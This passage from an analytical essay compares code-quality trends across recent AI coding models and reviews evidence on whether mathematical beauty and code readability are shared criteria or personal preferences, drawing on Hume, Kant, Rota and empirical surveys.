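| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |

OpenAI's models improved a good deal on both measures, while Anthropic's got slightly worse. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also wrote more eroded and verbose code than K2.5, although it passed more than twice as many checkpoints. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard uses a longer list of wasteful patterns and gives lower figures for verbosity, but it shows the same trends for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

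The tasks, the measurements and the basic prompt were the same for every model. But the averages include incorrect code, and a program that leaves out a difficult feature may look tidier as a result. Averaging only the correct code would leave very little to measure, since no agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. Each model also ran in its own company's agent program, and the newest models in the table are now several releases old.

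For comparison, 473 Python projects on GitHub had an average erosion of 0.34 and an average verbosity of 0.19. Many of these are mature, carefully maintained projects, whereas the agents had only been told to solve the problem. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell to 0.21. The list reduced erosion more than three successive releases had. But GPT-5.5 also passed fewer checkpoints, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. In most cases, agents given such instructions started with cleaner code, but it still got worse as they continued.

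### Why repositories can get worse while models get better

The quality of code in real projects depends on both what models write and what reviewers accept. Suppose 20% of an older model's changes are poor and reviewers catch three-quarters of them. Then 5 poor changes get in for every 100 proposed. If only 10% of a newer model's changes are poor, but busy reviewers now catch only a quarter of them, 7.5 get in. If the team also proposes three times as many changes in the same period, 22.5 poor changes get in instead of 5, even though the newer model's changes are poor half as often.

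In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had no Cursor configuration file. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of that file. In essence, they subtracted the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters to cancel out trends that affected both groups.

Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic analysers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and these increases persisted. Complexity still rose when He and colleagues adjusted for changes in the projects' growth rate, so the extra code doesn't explain the whole increase.

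The comparison projects may have used other AI tools, which would make AI's overall effect look smaller. More importantly, most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and He and colleagues estimated the effect of adopting it, not of improvements in its models. Teams that read every line of the code might have had different results with the same models.

Broader trends are even harder to interpret. Kadam cites an analysis by the company GitClear in which the share of copied code rose over time and the share of code that developers moved or reorganized fell. This could be because agents write new helpers instead of reusing old ones, or because people have stopped tidying up. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 of their human projects before and after January 2024 and found that 59% had become more eroded, though the typical increase was only 0.014. They think AI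 assistance may be responsible. But 53% of the human projects became more eroded over their sampled histories anyway, and the study had no comparison group of projects that avoided AI.

In a post on John D. Cook's blog, *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a developer who mostly used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 reports that agents commonly wrote two or three times as much code as necessary. The developer once spent half an hour getting an agent to write a few hundred lines and four hours getting it to simplify them. When tidying code takes longer than producing it, people have a reason to leave it clumsy. The most capable version of GPT-5.6 produced a good design for a hard problem when the developer pressed it to look carefully, and it did better than the less capable models. This is one person's experience, mostly with Python, but it suggests that a model's ability to design well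 can improve before its unprompted habits do.

METR warns that maintainers' standards may also change as agents write and review more of the code. If maintainers became more lenient, they could accept more AI-written patches in a future study even if the patches were no better.

### Different answers for different qualities

The best evidence of improvement is in how well working code fits the project around it. Recent OpenAI models have become clearly better at this, and Anthropic's have probably improved since Opus 4.7, though less steadily.

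Proofs from OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models have become much more concise, while those from Google's Flash models have become much wordier. All three companies' models got more problems right over the same period, so greater ability evidently doesn't determine how much a model writes.

Agents' code still tends to deteriorate as they extend it. OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 kept their code better organized than their predecessors did, but Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.7 showed no such improvement. Later models may well do better, but SlopCodeBench has no results for them yet.

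Hardly anyone has measured whether the ideas are becoming more elegant. There are more admired AI proofs than before, but people also give models more problems, and a few celebrated successes are weak evidence about the typical proof. A direct test would have several generations of models prove the same theorems. Someone would rewrite all the correct proofs in the same plain style, and mathematicians would then compare them without knowing which model wrote which.

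## Whether taste is a criterion or a preference

A blind comparison of proofs by old and new models would settle little if the mathematicians disagreed with one another, because the result would depend on which mathematicians the researchers asked. So it matters whether taste is a criterion, which people can apply well or badly, or a preference, like a liking for coffee.

Taste would be more than a preference if competent judges agreed more often than chance, could give reasons that changed each other's minds, and made judgements that predicted something besides their own approval. Agreement alone is not enough. Nearly everyone likes sugar, but someone who dislikes it isn't mistaken. Reasons help because other people can check them. For example, if a reviewer says that half of each warning will be lost when the project starts using a log file, others can check that against the code. Prediction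 is also needed, since judges might agree and persuade each other only because they had the same teachers.

### Hume's good judges

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the classic attempt to show that some judgements of beauty are better than others. Hume agreed that beauty is a feeling, but he thought that some objects are naturally suited to produce it and that some people are better placed to feel it. People often quote the essay for the opposite view, that beauty "exists merely in the mind which contemplates them". *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty* (Johnson and Steinerberger, 2019) does this, but the line is part of a sceptical position that Hume goes on to answer.

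In an example Hume borrowed from *Don Quixote*, two men taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, there is an old key tied to a leather strap at the bottom. Hume thought that good judges have this kind of delicacy, along with good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and that their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

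Critics have long complained that Hume's account of taste is circular. We need good judges to tell us which works are good, but we seem to recognize good judges by whether they like good works. Hume can partly answer this, because we can find out how much practice someone has had, or whether they have a grudge against the author, without first deciding which works are good. Delicacy is harder to establish without independent evidence, such as the key found in the barrel in Hume's example. Programmers often have such evidence, since later changes to the code can prove a reviewer right or wrong. It is much less clear what would show that a mathematician was right to find a proof ugly.

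### Kant's demand for agreement

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant argued that someone who finds a wine pleasant will readily add "to me", but someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone else agree, even though no rule or proof can compel them. He justified this demand by tracing the pleasure we take in beauty to a harmony between imagination and understanding, abilities that all people share.

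Commentators disagree about how far Kant's account of beauty applies to proofs. *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) cites the philosopher Angela Breitenbach's reconstruction of Kant, on which readers feel that a proof is beautiful when the proof fits their intellectual capabilities. Other commentators think Kant denied that mathematics is ever beautiful.

Kant's account of taste partly fits code review, because a maintainer who rejects a patch as ugly expects the programmer to see the problem too, and isn't just reporting a private dislike. But people can demand agreement without being entitled to it. People with the same basic abilities may still respond differently, since a proof that fits an algebraist's way of thinking may not fit a geometer's. People may also demand agreement less often than Kant supposed. Johnson and Steinerberger cite experiments suggesting that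 most laypeople regard judgements of beauty as subjective.

### Is "beautiful" another word for something else?

Taste would be easier to defend if words like "beautiful" referred to something testable. In *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty*, Rota (1997) held that mathematicians who call a proof beautiful really mean that it is enlightening, because it shows how the theorem fits among other results. On this view, a theorem's beauty is as objective as its truth.

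Rota, a mathematician and philosopher, also tried to explain why mathematicians say "beautiful" instead of "enlightening". He thought they dislike concepts that come in degrees, and that beauty, unlike enlightenment, is all or nothing. He also thought they make the "light bulb mistake" of remembering understanding as a sudden flash when it was a slow and painful process. *Mathematical beauty* (De Rosa, 2023) stresses the role of long familiarity in this account. For Rota, appreciating mathematical beauty took *Sitzfleisch*, the ability to sit at a desk for ten hours without getting up.

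Other philosophers have made the broader claim that aesthetic words disguise judgements about knowledge or usefulness. Rom Harré wrote in 1958 that we have no more right to assume that "elegant" is an aesthetic judgement of a proof than to assume that "good" is a moral one. Cain Todd supported his doubts about scientists' talk of beauty with a dilemma. If beauty goes along with truth, the connection is mysterious. If the two are independent, there should be beautiful theories with nothing to suggest that they are true, and Todd doubted that there are any. He thought it simpler to treat such praise as a judgement about knowledge.

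If that were right, mathematicians who call a proof beautiful should also tend to call it explanatory or useful. Inglis and Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read and to rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. These are some of the rank correlations with "beautiful":

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
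|---|---|
| Elegant | 0.75 |
| Pleasing | 0.68 |
| Ingenious | 0.60 |
| Enlightening | 0.57 |
| Deep | 0.53 |
| Useful | 0.32 |
| Explanatory | 0.20 |
| Simple | 0.08 |
| Practical | 0.06 |
| Ugly | −0.48 |

"Enlightening" correlates fairly well with "beautiful", as Rota would expect, but "elegant" and "pleasing" correlate significantly better. The weak correlations for "explanatory", "useful" and "practical" count against the broader claim. The mathematicians also treated beauty as a matter of degree, since 73% of them chose one of the three middle options on the five-point scale. A statistical analysis of all the ratings found four largely independent dimensions, which Inglis and Aberdein named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

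However, the study's aesthetic dimension includes the words "ingenious", "deep" and "insightful", which praise the thinking in a proof. The study gives good evidence that "beautiful" doesn't mean "useful", but much weaker evidence that the word doesn't praise an intellectual achievement.

The near-zero correlation with "simple" is surprising because mathematicians so often praise economy. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so people who try to think of a beautiful proof come up with a simple one. The correlation may also be low because each mathematician described a different proof, usually of a different theorem, whereas people who call a proof elegant are usually comparing it with other proofs of the same theorem. Proofs of deep theorems may be both more admired and more complicated than proofs of minor ones, which would hide a preference for the simpler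 of two proofs of the same theorem.

Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, tested Rota's view more directly with 146 second-year university students. The students read a version of Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. Given any list of these numbers, Cantor builds a new decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. It therefore differs from every number on the list.

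The students rated how well the words "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking" described the proof, for a total of 4 to 20. They also said how well they understood it, took a 12-question test on it and summarized it in up to 40 words. The aesthetic ratings correlated at 0.24 with students' reported understanding, but only 0.06 with their test scores and −0.02 with the quality of their summaries. Even among students who said they understood the proof very well, the aesthetic ratings ranged from 9 to 18.

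This is the most serious difficulty for Rota. If beauty were enlightenment, people who understood a proof equally well should not differ so much about its beauty. A defender could reply that enlightenment means seeing how a proof illuminates the rest of mathematics, which students in the second week of a course cannot yet see. Kinnear and Inglis looked separately at six questions about using the proof's ideas elsewhere, and the correlation was still only 0.13 and not significant. But they tested one proof on students at one university, and experts might respond differently.

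### Measuring agreement

Researchers can measure how far people agree about what is "beautiful" without defining the word. The obvious measure, the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict, can be misleading because some agreement is luck. In METR's study, maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written patches. If two reviewers each accepted 68% of patches at random, they would both accept a patch 46% of the time (0.68²) and both reject it 10% of the time (0.32²). They would agree on about 56% of patches without sharing any standards.

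Now suppose that two such reviewers actually agreed on 80 out of 100 patches. The 80 is hypothetical:

| | Expected by luck | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 46 | 58 |
| Both reject | 10 | 22 |
| They disagree | 44 | 20 |

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above luck with the most there could have been:

κ = (0.80 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) ≈ 0.54

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the reviewers had each accepted 90% of patches, chance alone would have produced 82% agreement, so the same 80% agreement would have been slightly worse than chance.

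A kappa of 0.54 would show that the reviewers agreed more than expected by chance, but not why. They might both recognize good design, or both dislike long patches.

Judges who agree only weakly as individuals can still form a reliable panel. If two judges' ratings have a correlation of r, and their differences are independent, the average ratings of two separate panels of k judges have a correlation of

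kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If individual judges' ratings correlate at only r = 0.2, the average ratings of two panels of 20 judges correlate at 0.83. The joint verdict of Hume's good judges could therefore be stable even if any two of them often disagreed.

In a study by Kinnear and Inglis, ten PhD students compared the undergraduates' summaries in pairs without a rubric, typically choosing the better one in about 14 seconds. When the researchers split the judges into two halves and scored the summaries from each half's choices, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.74. This suggests that people with mathematical training can agree quite well about quality without written criteria. But the summaries ranged from good ones to a blank entry, and judges agree more easily when the differences are large. Finished proofs in a prize competition might be much harder to tell apart.

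### Do mathematicians agree about beauty?

Mathematicians generally say they agree about which theorems are beautiful. De Rosa asked a group at the University of Milan about this after they had been naming beautiful theorems and agreeing on each one. They told her that agreement was almost unanimous, even among mathematicians from different countries who had never met.

In 1990, David Wells reported the beauty scores that 68 readers of *The Mathematical Intelligencer* had given to 24 theorems. He concluded that the idea of general agreement about beauty was "at best grossly oversimplified". Johnson and Steinerberger cite the survey as evidence of reasonable agreement. Both descriptions could be fair, since a group can have clear favourites on average, such as e^(iπ) = −1, while its members differ widely.

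In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) chose a proof that mathematicians had good reason to admire, L. M. Kelly's proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. The theorem is that for any finite set of points in the plane that don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. Kelly considers every pair made up of a line through two or more of the points and a point in the set that is not on that line, and picks the line L and point P that are closest together.

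Suppose L contains three of the points, and let F be the point where the perpendicular from P meets L. At least two of the three points are on the same side of F, counting F as part of both sides. Call the one nearer to F A and the other B. Then A is closer to the line PB than P is to L. But P and L were the closest pair, so L contains only two points.

Aigner and Ziegler put this proof in *Proofs from THE BOOK* and called it "simply the best". When 112 mathematicians rated it on the same four aesthetic words, 60.4% gave it a total below the midpoint of 12, and 31.5% gave it a total above. Neither their field nor their career stage predicted their ratings. People who gave the proof a high mark for one word tended to do so for the others, so careless answering doesn't explain the spread.

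This is good evidence against near-unanimity, but it has two weaknesses. First, the scale doesn't include "beautiful" or "elegant". Someone could love Kelly's argument and still deny that it is profound, much as Hardy separated a theorem's beauty from its seriousness. Second, ratings of a single proof can't show whether mathematicians agree about which proofs are better. One might give Kelly's proof 16 and a long calculation 10, while a stricter colleague gives them 10 and 4. They would rank the proofs the same way despite disagreeing about every score. A comparison of several proofs of the same theorem would be more informative.

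Mathematicians may also agree in conversation because they influence each other. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein showed Kelly's proof to another group, of whom 194 gave usable answers, and told half of them that it came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Pure mathematicians who were told this rated the proof's aesthetics at 12.69 on average, compared with 10.55 for those who were not (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.71 to 3.58). Applied mathematicians, who are probably less familiar with Erdős's joke, showed no such effect. Naming the source had no clear effect on ratings of the proof's intricacy, precision or usefulness.

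Inglis and Aberdein interpret this as social conformity, and compare it with Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people misjudged the length of a line after hearing others give the wrong answer. They point out that, unlike the length of a line, the beauty of a proof can't be settled by measurement. The mathematicians may still have been behaving sensibly, because learning that experts chose a proof for its beauty is a reason to look harder for what they saw.

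To better test whether taste responds to reasons, researchers could tell one group only where the proof came from, and give another group a reason to admire it without naming the source. For example, they could point out that the whole proof rests on a single choice, the closest pair. If the reason changed more people's judgements than the source did, that would be evidence that taste is a criterion rather than a preference.

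People can agree to some extent about the aesthetics of mathematics without mathematical training. Johnson and Steinerberger had 300 people, 200 of whom had not studied mathematics beyond school according to The Psychologist, rate how similar each of four simple mathematical arguments was to each of four landscape paintings. The answers were not random. For instance, people found the usual trick for adding up the first n whole numbers particularly similar to a painting of Suffolk by John Constable. In a separate experiment, people's judgements of beauty depended mainly on elegance, profundity and clarity, for both the arguments and the paintings.

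The agreement was slight, however. Inglis and Aberdein note that no artwork was ever the closest match for more than 37% of participants, compared with 25% expected by chance. Two people chosen at random would therefore pick the same painting at most about 34% of the time (0.37² + 0.37² + 0.26²), a kappa of about 0.12. Agreement can thus be statistically well established and still be too weak to use as a standard. Matching an argument with a painting is also an odd task, and people might do it using something unrelated to beauty.

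### Do programmers agree about good code?

Programmers can more easily show that their taste predicts something, because people keep using and changing code after it is written. For *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (2009), Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer asked 120 people to rate the readability of short pieces of code. They built a program that predicted the ratings from simple features such as line length and the number of identifiers. It was right about 80% of the time, and it predicted the group's average opinion better than a typical member did.

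A program could not do this unless the raters had a good deal in common. Buse and Weimer also found that code their program scored as less readable tended to change more often and have more reported defects. The ratings therefore seem to reflect more than approval. But as with CodeHealth scores, the difficulty of the task could explain both the low scores and the extra changes and defects.

Raters agree less about differences that are supposed to be matters of choice. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experts to compare 2,944 pairs of short Python programs. The two programs in each pair did the same job but differed in commenting, modularity, computational complexity or readability. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strong preference for one program) to 5 (strong preference for the other), with no neutral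 option.

These are the average differences between two experts' ratings of the same pair:

| What the programs differed in | Average difference between two experts |
|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

Two people who picked each of the six numbers equally often at random would differ by an average of 35/18, or about 1.94. The experts differed almost that much about comments, but real people don't use every number equally often, and the difference expected by chance depends on how often they use each one. Mokhova and colleagues chose not to calculate kappa or a similar statistic because they didn't think subjective preferences should have a correct answer. Their averages therefore can't show how much the experts agreed beyond chance, although they do suggest more such agreement about readability than about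 commenting.

One of their examples is a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers. One version has a single comment, and the other has a comment for nearly every step, such as a note that the function returns 0 when n is 1, right above the line that does this. One expert gave the pair a 5, strongly preferring the version with more comments. The other two gave it a 1. The average difference between two experts' scores is (4 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 2.7.

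Even here, the experts may not have disagreed about comments in general. Mokhova and colleagues used a small language model, CodeGemma-7B, to write the opposite version of each program in the commenting and modularity pairs, and reviewed the results by hand. A programmer who values good comments could reasonably dislike ones that repeat the code. The example also has a bug unrelated to comments. The function crashes when n is 0 because its check rejects only negative numbers.

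The models in the study chose less consistently than a person with settled tastes would. The researchers asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs, one fitting each description. GPT-5 mini's choice of program matched its choice of description only 25% of the time, so it usually picked the program that fitted the description it had rejected. Qwen3-8B's choices matched 90% of the time, but only because it chose by position, and it never kept the same choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options. The experts did not take the same test, so it can't show that they would have been more consistent.

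The researchers compared each expert with the other experts, but each model with the experts' average. In the Fibonacci example the average is about 2.3, so a model that answered 2 would be only about 0.3 away, although none of the experts chose 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lower overall figure, 1.49 against the experts' 1.74, therefore doesn't mean that it agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other.

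On present evidence, judgements of readability have the best claim to be more than preferences, because people agree on them fairly well and they correlate with defects and later changes. The case for mathematical beauty is weaker. Mathematicians differ about individual proofs, and the studies have not shown that their admiration predicts anything else, such as whether other mathematicians will reuse the method, mostly because few people have looked. Whether beauty is a sign of truth has proved just as hard to test. These studies also don't show, in either field, whether reasons change people's minds. Mokhova and colleagues collected written reasons from 26 of their experts, but didn't show those reasons to the other experts and ask for new ratings.

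### What disagreement means for evaluation

Judges may disagree because they have different readers or purposes in mind, answer inconsistently, or like different things. Anyone scoring a model's work should treat these cases differently, as the Fibonacci ratings of 5, 1 and 1 illustrate.

If the ratings are noisy, each expert might judge the same pair differently a week later. Averaging is then the right response, and adding judges will improve the estimate. Researchers can measure the noise by showing the experts some of the same pairs again after a delay.

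If the experts had different readers in mind, averaging would be a mistake. The first may have been thinking of a beginner who needs every step explained, and the other two of a colleague who would have to scroll past the explanations. A version with a moderate number of comments might suit neither reader. Hume allowed for such differences when he said that a man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Many of the 25 software engineers whom Mokhova and colleagues surveyed beforehand said that the importance of such qualities depended on the project and its requirements. In some cases where GPT-5 mini disagreed with the experts about complexity, it preferred code that is usually fast, while the experts may have been thinking of the worst case.

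Evaluators can address disagreements about taste by naming the reader and the purpose before asking for a judgement. If experts disagree about which version of some code is "better" but mostly agree about which is better for a beginner, they share a criterion and were answering different questions when they disagreed. Evaluators can then report a separate score for each purpose.

If judges have the same reader in mind and each gives the same answer when asked again, any remaining disagreement is probably a matter of preference. More judges won't resolve it, because there may be no correct answer. It makes sense to leave that quality out of the overall score and let users choose, as they already choose how an editor indents their code.

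Existing methods often fail to separate noise from personal preference. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* separates the articulability gap, the part of shared preference that written criteria fail to capture, from individual variation, but it puts noise and personal preference into a single term. An ordinary reward model can't separate them either. If people choose the version of the code with more comments 60% of the time, the reward model learns to give comments the same advantage whether each person chooses inconsistently or 60% of people always want comments and 40% never do. The choice of version hardly matters in the first case, but in the second, a model that always adds comments will please 60% of its users and annoy the rest every time. Developers could tell the two cases apart by recording who made each choice and asking the same people more than once.
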